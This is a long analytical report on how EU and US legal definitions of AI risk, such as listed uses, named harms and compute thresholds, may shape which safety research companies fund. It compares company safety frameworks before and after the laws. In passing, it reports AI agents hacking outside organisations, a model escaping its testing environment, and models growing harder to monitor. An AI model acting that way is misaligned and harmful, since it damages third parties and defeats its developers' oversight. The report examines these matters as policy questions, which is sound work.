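# How legal definitions of AI risk shape which safety research is funded and done

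## The legal definitions: listed uses, named risks and compute thresholds

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. It covers largely unrelated problems. Some researchers measure whether software that ranks job applicants treats women worse than men. Others test whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether a capable model would resist being switched off. AI companies do a large part of this work, and universities, government institutes and specialist testing firms do much of the rest. All of them have limited money and staff.

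Since 2023, governments have begun to define AI's dangers in law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most extensive example, and California and New York have passed narrower statutes for the most powerful models. To set their scope, these laws use legal risk categories, which are classes of AI system, model or harm that a law names and attaches duties to. These categories may lead researchers to focus on whatever the laws name. Alternatively, legislators may have mostly copied what companies and researchers already worried about, in which case the laws reflect existing priorities without changing them. Deciding between these explanations requires some knowledge of what the laws demand and who must comply.

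Legislators have defined AI risk by use (such as hiring, credit scoring or border control), by named harm (such as a biological attack) and by the amount of computation used to train a model. The AI Act uses all three definitions, in different chapters, and they have very different consequences for professional AI testers.

### Listed uses

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which are subject to most of the law's duties. The third covers systems such as chatbots, whose makers mainly have to disclose that users are dealing with a machine. All other systems face no new obligations, and the Commission expects most AI systems to fall into this group.

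AI can be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in an already regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or if it is intended for a use on the European Union's high-risk list, *Annex III*. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count. For example, the list includes credit scoring but not financial fraud detection, pricing for life and health insurance but not motor insurance, and software intended to sway voters but not software for organising a campaign's logistics. Because classification depends on the intended purpose, the same language model can be high-risk when a company sells it for sorting CVs and unregulated when the company sells it for sorting stock.

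The CV software, for example, falls under point 4(a) of the annex, which covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The Act lets a provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) avoid high-risk status if the system does only a narrow procedural task or otherwise poses no significant risk, but systems that profile people can never use this exception. One of the European Commission's worked examples, a system whose recommendations affect which candidates employers see and which vacancies jobseekers see, cannot use it, and a program that ranks applicants probably couldn't either.

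The provider then has to do something close to research. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the data duties in their amended form, requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against the biases it finds, and identify gaps in the data. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom customers will use the system. In practice, the provider has to assemble past applications, check whether groups such as older applicants or women returning from a career break are underrepresented, run the software, and compare results between groups. If the software shortlisted 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women with similar qualifications, the provider would have to look for the cause and deal with it. However, Article 10 does not set a maximum acceptable gap or specify a statistical measure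 of fairness. The Act leaves such detail to technical standards.

Besides the bias work, the provider must run a risk management process, write technical documentation, register the system in a public EU database and report serious incidents. Employers who use the software must assign someone to oversee it and must tell workers' representatives and applicants about it. Before selling hiring software, the provider must also carry out a conformity assessment itself, which is a formal check that the system meets the requirements. Within the high-risk list, the Act gives independent assessors a role only for biometrics. The register of assessors' specialisms that the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added to the Act accordingly has codes for the biometric uses and none for the other seven areas. The law therefore creates work for the provider's own engineers and any consultants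 they choose to hire, but it does not create a compulsory market in outside bias testing.

European data protection law hinders this kind of testing because it restricts the use of data on people's ethnicity, which is needed to check for ethnic bias. The amended Act makes an exception for bias detection. A provider may process sensitive data if synthetic or anonymised data will not do, but it must pseudonymise the data, keep other parties from accessing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The exception also covers systems and models outside the high-risk list, but it does not oblige anyone to look for bias in them. For fairness research, this permission may matter as much as the duty to test. It is less useful to academics, though, because the bar on access by other parties means a university team could not obtain a company's sensitive data under the exception.

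### Named harms

General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products, so their providers cannot foresee every use. A list of uses therefore suits these models badly, and the AI Act regulates them separately. For the most capable ones, it introduces systemic risk, which it defines broadly as actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that stems from the model's high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale.

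Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of such models to perform state-of-the-art evaluations, including documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, used to judge a risk. In adversarial testing, better known as red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave or to get round its safeguards. Recital 114, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, adds that providers should evaluate a model in particular before its first release, by "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate.

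The Code of Practice names particular dangers to test for, which Article 55 does not. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission in a process that involved nearly 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It is voluntary, but providers that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign have to show compliance another way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

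The Code's chapter on safety and security contains four specified systemic risks, which signatories must always assess:

- CBRN risks, meaning that a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or worse;
- cyber offence, meaning that it enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
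- harmful manipulation, meaning that somebody uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take important decisions.

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) mentions "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the other four. But while a signatory must assess cyber offence whatever it thinks of the danger, it must fully assess discrimination only if its own review concludes that discrimination by the model could be a systemic risk. If legal categories steer research inside companies, this difference is one place where the effect should show.

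The work the Code requires is much more open-ended than the bias checks on a hiring tool. It includes risk modelling, which means setting out step by step how a model could contribute to a disaster. For a biological attack, the steps might be choosing a pathogen, obtaining it, growing it and releasing it. Evaluators then test how much the model helps at each step. The methods the Code mentions include question-and-answer sets, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. The Code also calls for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. Where the Act allows a company to test its own model, the Code in most cases also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. This requirement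 comes closer to guaranteeing demand for research services than anything in the rules for listed uses.

California took a narrower approach to harm. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The statute defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and it must come about in one of a few ways:

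- the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Three of the EU's four specified risks are recognisable here, but harmful manipulation is missing. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up from many small events, however large the total. A million unfair loan refusals would not qualify, nor would a slow decline in teenagers' mental health.

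SB 53 requires less testing than the Code but more publication. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from its internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The statute prescribes no particular evaluation. A company whose framework promises little has few commitments to keep, but it must still publish the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Most large developers had safety frameworks before the law, and have since rewritten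 them or added separate compliance documents.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Legislators then amended it to follow California's text closely. It differs mainly in setting a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

### Compute thresholds

A law that names the harms companies must assess also has to specify which companies must assess them. For this, legislators have used training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million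 billion operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach that total.

The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far, and estimates that training a model at this threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Compute is useful to regulators because developers can estimate it before a model exists, whereas they can measure the model's abilities only afterwards. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that it is not among the most advanced, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it has equivalent impact. Providers must notify the Commission when they develop a model with systemic risk, including an open-source one, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps identify which models count as general-purpose.

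California's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and the count includes later fine-tuning. The provider of a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore fall under the EU's evaluation duties but entirely outside SB 53. Even above California's threshold, the fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue over $500 million.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had already used the 10^26 figure. It required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above that size and to share the results of their red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, a rare case of a compute threshold that varied with the danger. The order's definition of a powerful "dual-use" model mentioned CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and the evasion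 of human control. This was almost two years before the EU's Code and SB 53 appeared, so the later laws can hardly have put those three concerns on anyone's agenda.

### What applies now

The duties do not all apply yet, and some no longer do. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Position |
|---|---|
| AI Act: uses on the high-risk list | Duties begin on 2 December 2027; the original date was 2 August 2026 |
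| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | Duties begin on 2 August 2028; the original date was 2 August 2027 |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
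| US testing framework of June 2026 | Voluntary; the government has withheld the details |

The later dates for high-risk systems come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. The delay was largely due to technical standards that were not ready. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023 and wanted them by August 2025. Without them, a provider of hiring software would have known that it had to deal with bias but not what would satisfy an inspector.

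The delay makes the law's influence hard to measure. The duties attached to the high-risk list have never applied, so any effect on research so far must come from anticipation. There was some anticipation, since more than 230 companies signed pledges under the AI Pact, a Commission scheme for early compliance, but signing one takes little effort. The amendment also keeps a rule that exempts a private company's system from the Act if it was on the market before the new date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and keeps the same design might never face the bias duties. The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk category, so that AI used solely for user assistance, convenience or quality control no longer counts as a product's safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

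The timetable for duties on general-purpose models did not change. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a Wilson Sonsini client note, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also commission independent evaluations, as Lawfare notes, so it could buy safety research as well as supervise models.

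The Commission used its new powers quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, contrasts the requests with the "very cooperative" approach of the year before. In the autumn the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents hacked outside organisations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a second round of questions in November. The Commission, which can fine both companies, asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which is an open research problem.

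Uuk also reports on an open letter to EU leaders that criticizes the most demanding obligations for relying on providers' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

The United States has no comparable federal statute. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The framework may not be voluntary in practice. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of the order says the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and calls the outcome a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which risks the government tests for,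 or whether companies have changed their own testing to match.

### The exemption for research

None of these laws imposes duties on scientists in general, and the AI Act explicitly exempts scientific research. It excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development on any other system or model before it reaches the market or enters service. The European Union explains in Recital 25 that the law should "respect freedom of science" and should not undermine research.

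Products that come out of the research lose the exemption when they go on sale. The Act also covers AI systems that scientists use in their work but that were not built solely for research. Tests on members of the public in real-world conditions have their own rules, including informed consent.

The boundary is harder to find for general-purpose models, because the Act exempts testing before release but also expects providers to evaluate their most capable models before release. These provisions are consistent if evaluation is a condition of release, so that a laboratory may experiment freely with a systemic-risk model but must evaluate it before shipping it. That reading leaves a gap when a model causes harm from inside the laboratory. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes its testing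 environment, as in the hacking incidents. A company that uses a model internally for its own business may also have "put it into service" under the Act, since the definition of that phrase for AI systems includes a provider's own use.

Public bodies are a partial exception, because governments can direct them to do technical work. Order 14110 instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write guidelines for red-teaming, and SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for research. But a doctoral student who studies bias in hiring software has no duties under the AI Act and is free to drop the subject. The law can influence that student's work only indirectly. A software company with a duty under Article 10 may want the student's method, a public agency may offer a grant or a testing contract, or a supervisor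 may decide the topic is worth three years of work simply because hiring is on an official list.

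## Theory: how a legal definition could change what gets researched

Law can affect the choice of research topic more directly than in the doctoral student's case. A company that signs the Code of Practice must assess cyber offence, so it has to build or buy the tests. A legal risk category may also work through budgets, vocabulary or the boxes on a form. Economists, political scientists and sociologists worked out most of these mechanisms in other fields, from schoolteaching to psychiatry. Some of their theories imply that a new category would redirect research, while others imply that it would mainly change what people call their work.

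### Orders and vetoes

*Science and Politics at the FDA* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2010), an interview with the Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter, describes the US Food and Drug Administration's "directive power", which is its ability to order companies to do things such as meet manufacturing requirements. An AI law would name a risk and attach a duty to it. Managers would then have to show that their company meets the duty, so they would assign staff or hire an outside evaluator. The law would have no direct effect on a company that already does more than the duty requires. For example, a laboratory with a large team working on biological weapons risks will not change its plans because a law tells it to test for them.

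According to Carpenter, the FDA's ability to refuse a new drug, which he calls gatekeeping power, has a less visible influence. A company may abandon a promising compound halfway through clinical trials because it expects a refusal, and the public rarely hears about it. The EU's AI Office can fine companies, which gives them some reason to guess what it will want, even though it does not approve models before release.

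Companies may start guessing what a law will require long before it applies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Many of these studies indicate that companies wrote internal policies, created specialist roles and set aside resources because they expected regulation. Employees who wanted to do responsible AI work also cited the prospect of a law to persuade their managers. Most of the studies concern predictive systems, so the finding applies better to makers of hiring software than to developers of the largest general-purpose models.

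### A laboratory with 100 staff-weeks

What a binding duty does to other research depends on the budget. Suppose a laboratory has 100 staff-weeks for safety research and three risks to study, A, B and C, to which it gives weights of 3, 1 and 2. The first week on a risk teaches more than the fiftieth, and a square root is a simple way to represent this. The laboratory chooses the weeks a, b and c to maximise

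3√a + 1√b + 2√c, where a + b + c = 100.

If the laboratory has divided its time in the best way, one more week is worth the same on every risk, since otherwise it could gain by moving a week from one risk to another. An extra week on a risk with weight w and t weeks of work is worth about w/(2√t), so the time spent on each risk is proportional to the square of its weight. The squares for A, B and C are 9, 1 and 4, so the laboratory spends about 64 weeks on A, 7 on B and 29 on C.

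A law now lists A and B, and requires at least 30 weeks on each. A already gets more than that, but B needs 23 more weeks. If the budget is fixed, the laboratory has 70 weeks left and divides them between A and C in the ratio 9 to 4. C, which is unlisted, falls to about 22 weeks, and A falls to about 48 even though the law lists it. This reallocation lowers the value of the laboratory's research, by its own measure, by about 5 per cent, from 37.4 to 35.6. Society may still gain, because a company can easily give too little weight to harms to people who aren't its customers.

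The laboratory could expand to about 123 staff-weeks, which would let it do the required work on B and restore A and C to their old levels. A laboratory that can hire as many researchers as it likes at a constant cost would expand, because an extra week on A or C is worth as much as before. If it cannot find qualified people, it would have to reallocate, at least until it had trained some.

The laboratory could also meet the rule by relabelling work it already does. Suppose that 23 of the 64 weeks on A go into tests that could plausibly count as evidence about B. If the laboratory files those tests under B, it can report 41 weeks on A and 30 on B, which satisfies both duties without changing the research. In practice, relabelling is hard to distinguish from accurate reporting, since a test of whether an AI agent can break into a server does bear on both cyber offence and loss of control.

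| Staff-weeks | A (listed) | B (listed) | C (unlisted) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 64 | 7 | 29 | 100 |
| Reallocation | 48 | 30 | 22 | 100 |
| Expansion | 64 | 30 | 29 | 123 |
| Relabelling, as reported | 41 | 30 | 29 | 100 |
| Relabelling, as done | 64 | 7 | 29 | 100 |

The example leaves out other companies, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually supplies firms that build products on it. Economic models of this supply chain give conflicting results on whether a minimum standard raises total safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose technology and a specialist that adapts it. In this model, a weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than having no rule at all. This could happen, for example, if the creator does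 less safety work because the law will make the specialist do more.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, adds several competing specialists that bargain with the developer over fees. In this model, a minimum standard at either end of the chain raises investment in safety instead of backfiring. Tsoy attributes the earlier result to a simplified treatment of costs and to the absence of competition and bargaining. Strict standards still reduce profits and might drive the developer out of the market, so even in this model a stricter duty does not guarantee more safety work.

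### Easily measured risks

A regulator can enforce a duty only if it can check the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained how work that is easy to check can crowd out the rest. In their model, a principal, such as an employer, wants an agent to do several tasks but sees only imperfect signals of the agent's effort. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills the tests measure and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss.

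With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus for the measured task equals the following expression, scaled down to allow for noise in the measurement and the agent's dislike of risk:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much effort on the unmeasured task raises its own marginal cost. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a building contractor whose unmeasured work, such as attention to detail, is essential to the customer. The best contract for this work pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would make the contractor abandon the unmeasured work. If the tasks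 make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and a bonus for the measured task increases effort on both.

If the regulator is the principal and the laboratory is the agent, this theory predicts a bias even among the four specified systemic risks. A company can easily give the AI Office a model's score on a set of biology questions, but it would struggle to quantify the chance that the model escapes human control in untested conditions. A laboratory that expected an inspection would therefore favour the biology tests, although the Code lists both risks.

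The analogy is imperfect, because the AI Office punishes failures and does not pay bonuses. The bias would also be smaller if the two kinds of testing shared tools, or if researchers cared enough about loss of control to study it anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus. Their analysis of job design suggests reducing the bias by giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A laboratory could set up a separate team for compliance tests, which would free exploratory researchers from the pressure to produce scores but would not protect their budget.

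### Shared terms and standard forms

A regulator can influence scientists it has no authority over. Carpenter calls this conceptual power, the FDA's ability to shape "the vocabulary, methods, and tools of medicine and drug development". One of his examples is the three-phase system of clinical trials, which other countries copied. The Code of Practice might do something similar for human uplift studies. If companies and governments came to expect these studies as evidence about biological risks, an academic who wanted to influence either group would have a reason to run one.

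This kind of power probably takes time to acquire. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Carpenter's book on the FDA, explains his view that an agency's power rests on its reputation, including for technical competence and fair procedure. The AI Office is only a few years old and has had little time to earn that kind of reputation.

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) describes how people build classifications into forms, databases and software until hardly anyone notices them. Its main case is the International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to compile statistics on illness and causes of death. The original version had about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the census sheets then in use. People also rearrange the world until a classification appears true, a process Bowker and Star call convergence. If doctors record only physical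 symptoms and offer only physical treatments, schizophrenia will look like a purely chemical disorder, because the records contain no evidence to the contrary.

Something similar could happen with AI incidents. A reporting form with a box for each of the four specified systemic risks would produce statistics on those risks, and researchers who need data would probably use them. Other harms would go into a box marked "other", where they are harder to count. The Code's instruction to search for further systemic risks works like an "other" box, and discrimination by a general-purpose model falls under it. Bowker and Star also note that standards are difficult and expensive to change, so a form or database could keep influencing research after a government repealed the duty behind it.

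A category can spread this way without being precise. Bowker and Star use the term boundary object for something that several communities adapt to their own needs while still recognising it as the same thing. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) applies the idea to the AI Act and argues that legal uncertainty lets different groups negotiate what the Act's abstract requirements mean. A lawyer and a machine-learning engineer can both work on "loss of control" and mean different things by it. Researchers may therefore help decide what a category covers after legislators have named it.

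### Compliance on paper

Vague requirements also let companies comply without changing much. In *Working Law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016) identified three factors that contribute to this symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries, such as the lawyers and compliance staff who interpret a rule for an organisation. Her evidence came from American employment law. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, summarising her 1992 article, explains that the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, and employers had to work out for themselves what the word meant and how to measure compliance. Deng and colleagues, who also draw on Edelman, write that companies can then adopt formal procedures that courts accept as evidence of due diligence, even when the underlying practices stay the same.

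Parts of AI law meet these conditions. Article 10 of the AI Act doesn't specify how to measure fairness, SB 53 lets developers choose their evaluations, and law firms already advise companies on the AI Act. Deng and colleagues suggest that symbolic compliance may be emerging in companies' work on responsible AI. The Code leaves less room for symbolic compliance because it usually requires outside evaluators.

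Symbolic compliance also takes time away from research. If the laboratory in the example spent five of its 100 weeks on documents and changed nothing else, work on every risk would shrink by 5 per cent.

Relabelling research may also end up changing it. Bowker and Star mention psychoanalysts who must describe patients in the terms of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, psychiatry's standard list of disorders, before insurers will pay. The manual's biomedical approach contradicts psychoanalytic theory, yet the psychoanalysts have come to use its terms as shorthand with each other. A safety team that files its old tests under "harmful manipulation" might likewise begin to hire people and plan work under that heading.

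### Two rival explanations

All these mechanisms begin with the law, but research and law could also match because researchers and laboratories defined the dangers first and legislators copied them. Order 14110 covered three of the Code's four specified risks before the Code did, and some companies' own policies came before the order. Legislators have few other places to find such concepts, and independent experts drafted the Code.

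Legislators also need duties that companies can carry out, which favours risks that already have tests. Measurable risks would then attract both research and legal attention, so the pattern that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts would appear even if the law had no effect on research. Edelman's work also suggests that existing practice can shape the law, because companies help to define what the law requires when courts accept company procedures as proof of compliance.

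This explanation covers only where the categories came from. A law that copies an existing list can still have effects. It might spread one laboratory's practices to competitors that had ignored them, or preserve a list that researchers would otherwise have revised.

Alternatively, something else, such as profit, may drive both research and law. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot offers customers unqualified legal advice. This hurts the agencies' reputation, so they will train the AI model further or pay its developer to do so. In Tsoy's analysis, the developer has a reason to invest in safety even if it bears none of the blame, because a safer AI model earns higher fees. However, it may invest too little, since it does not receive the full benefit. Deng and colleagues similarly report that work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies when customers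 asked for it. Customers who complain about a chatbot may also complain to their representatives, which could lead to a law.

Profit explains research on everyday failures better than research on catastrophes. Tsoy's model covers toxic language, bad advice and similar failures, and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. Most victims of a biological attack would never have bought anything from the developer, so market pressure to prevent one is weaker. Philanthropy could fund that work instead. A foundation worried about engineered pandemics might pay for research on dangerous capabilities and also for the policy advice that leads to a law. The research would then grow at about the time the law passed, and the law would appear to have caused research that the foundation was funding anyway. A serious accident could create the same false impression by alarming companies and legislators at the same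 time.

### What each account predicts

The accounts can all be partly true, and different ones may hold for different risks. They do, however, lead to different expectations.

| | Law redirects research | Law changes only the labels | Research shaped the law | Profit or philanthropy drives both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Work grows once a law, or a credible draft, lists the risk | Legal terms appear in documents; the work continues as before | Work grows first, and its trend does not change when the law arrives | Work follows sales, accidents or donations |
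| Content | New tests take the form that the law asks for | Old tests appear under new headings | The law describes tests already in use | Tests answer customers' or donors' questions |
| Unlisted risks | Work shrinks under a fixed budget and holds steady if the budget grows | No change, apart from time lost to paperwork | No change when the law arrives | Work grows wherever customers or donors care |
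| Total spending | Rises under expansion, stays level under reallocation | Only legal and administrative costs rise | No jump when the law arrives | Follows revenue or donations |
| Category removed | Work shrinks, though slowly if forms and databases remain | The labels disappear and the work continues | Work continues | Work continues while the money lasts |

Timing doesn't reliably show whether a law changed research or research shaped the law, because companies that anticipate a law will start work before it passes. Anticipation should be strongest in companies that expect the duties to apply to them. If exempt companies and universities increased the same work at the same time, a common cause would be more likely than anticipation.

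To judge the effect of a definition's content, the most useful cases are listed risks that laboratories previously neglected, like B in the example. A rise in tests for harmful manipulation would therefore be better evidence of the Code's influence than a rise in CBRN testing, because neither Order 14110's definition nor SB 53 includes manipulation.

Work on unlisted risks should be measured in staff or money, because percentages can mislead. In the example, C still gets 29 weeks after the expansion, but its share of the total falls from 29 to 23 per cent. Someone who saw only the shares would wrongly conclude that the law had taken resources from C. Total spending is also hard to interpret in a fast-growing industry, because safety budgets may rise with everything else. A compute threshold could help by creating a natural experiment, in which similar companies fall on either side of the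 threshold and only some of them acquire new duties.

Removing a category from the legal definition distinguishes the accounts most clearly, because only the first predicts that the work itself will shrink. But this test works only if no other law imposes the same duty. A company that sells its models in Europe would still have to test them for cyber offence after an American repeal, so its research might look unaffected by law when European law was sustaining it.

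## Company documents: which risks the labs tracked before and after the laws

AI companies began to publish safety frameworks in September 2023, almost two years before the EU's Code of Practice appeared. Companies use these frameworks to state which severe risks they track and what they will do as their models become more capable. They revise the frameworks often, so comparing dated versions can show whether a company changed its list of risks when a law arrived.

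Comparing a company's documents from before and after the laws gives good evidence of when it adopted a risk category, and shared wording can show where the category came from. Research effort is harder to judge this way because frameworks rarely mention staff or money. A company can also relabel old work, or remove a heading while the work continues in another department. The reason it gives for a change may not be the main one.

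Harmful manipulation is the most informative risk to follow, because SB 53 leaves it out and few companies had chosen to track it themselves.

### The voluntary lists

According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first version came out on 19 September 2023, the month before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, describes the company as the third frontier developer to adopt one. Also in May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies, and four more joined later.

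METR, an organisation that tests AI models, proposed this kind of policy in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. METR found that the policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, in which a model speeds up AI development by doing the work of expert researchers. The table below counts the policies that cover each risk, based on METR's short description of each policy.

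| Risk | Policies covering it, out of 12 | Must signatories of the Code always assess it? | Does SB 53 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 | Yes, within CBRN | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Not by name | Not by name |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomy | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 | Yes | No |
| Discrimination | 2 | No | No |

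For weapons and cyberattacks, the Code mostly repeats what companies had already chosen to track. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all track both, as do smaller developers such as G42. These risks resemble A in the earlier example, which already received more work than the law required.

Neither the Code nor SB 53 has a separate heading for automated AI research, yet half of the companies tracked it, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept it in the versions they published in 2026. If legal lists led companies to drop unlisted risks, this risk should have been affected, but the companies' headings show no such gap. By contrast, only Cohere and NVIDIA cover discrimination, and METR notes that these two companies emphasise the risks of particular uses instead of concentrating on catastrophes.

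Companies could have written to the Code's headings months before the final text existed, so its publication date is not a sharp dividing line between company documents. An early version of METR's sample framework for a hypothetical developer followed the third draft of the Code. METR, which had helped to start the voluntary policies, updated the framework in August 2025, drawing primarily on the Code and secondarily on its own comparison of company policies (METR, 2025).

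### OpenAI: persuasion out, manipulation in

OpenAI went in the opposite direction three months before the Code came out, when it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) that it would handle persuasion risks outside its safety framework. It would rely instead on its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. That left three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

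The same update introduced five criteria for tracking a risk, which had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed. The last is a likely candidate, since a propaganda campaign usually takes time and its opponents can answer it. Measurability is another likely candidate. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, inspections should push effort towards risks that are easy to measure. But OpenAI had adopted a preference for measurable risks before anybody could inspect the company, so a later concentration on such risks would not prove that the law caused that concentration.

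Manipulation returned in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet SB 53 and the Code. The framework is undated, but it refers to SB 53 as a law in force, so it must be later than the voluntary update. Its four headings are the same as the Code's: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as the inability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is the Code's idea, and adds SB 53's clause on autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. Its definition of systemic risk includes California's figures for deaths and damage.

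OpenAI's documents provide about as clear evidence of a law's influence as documents can. The company considered the risk, removed it from its own framework, and then listed it in a document whose stated purpose is to explain how the company meets its regulatory obligations.

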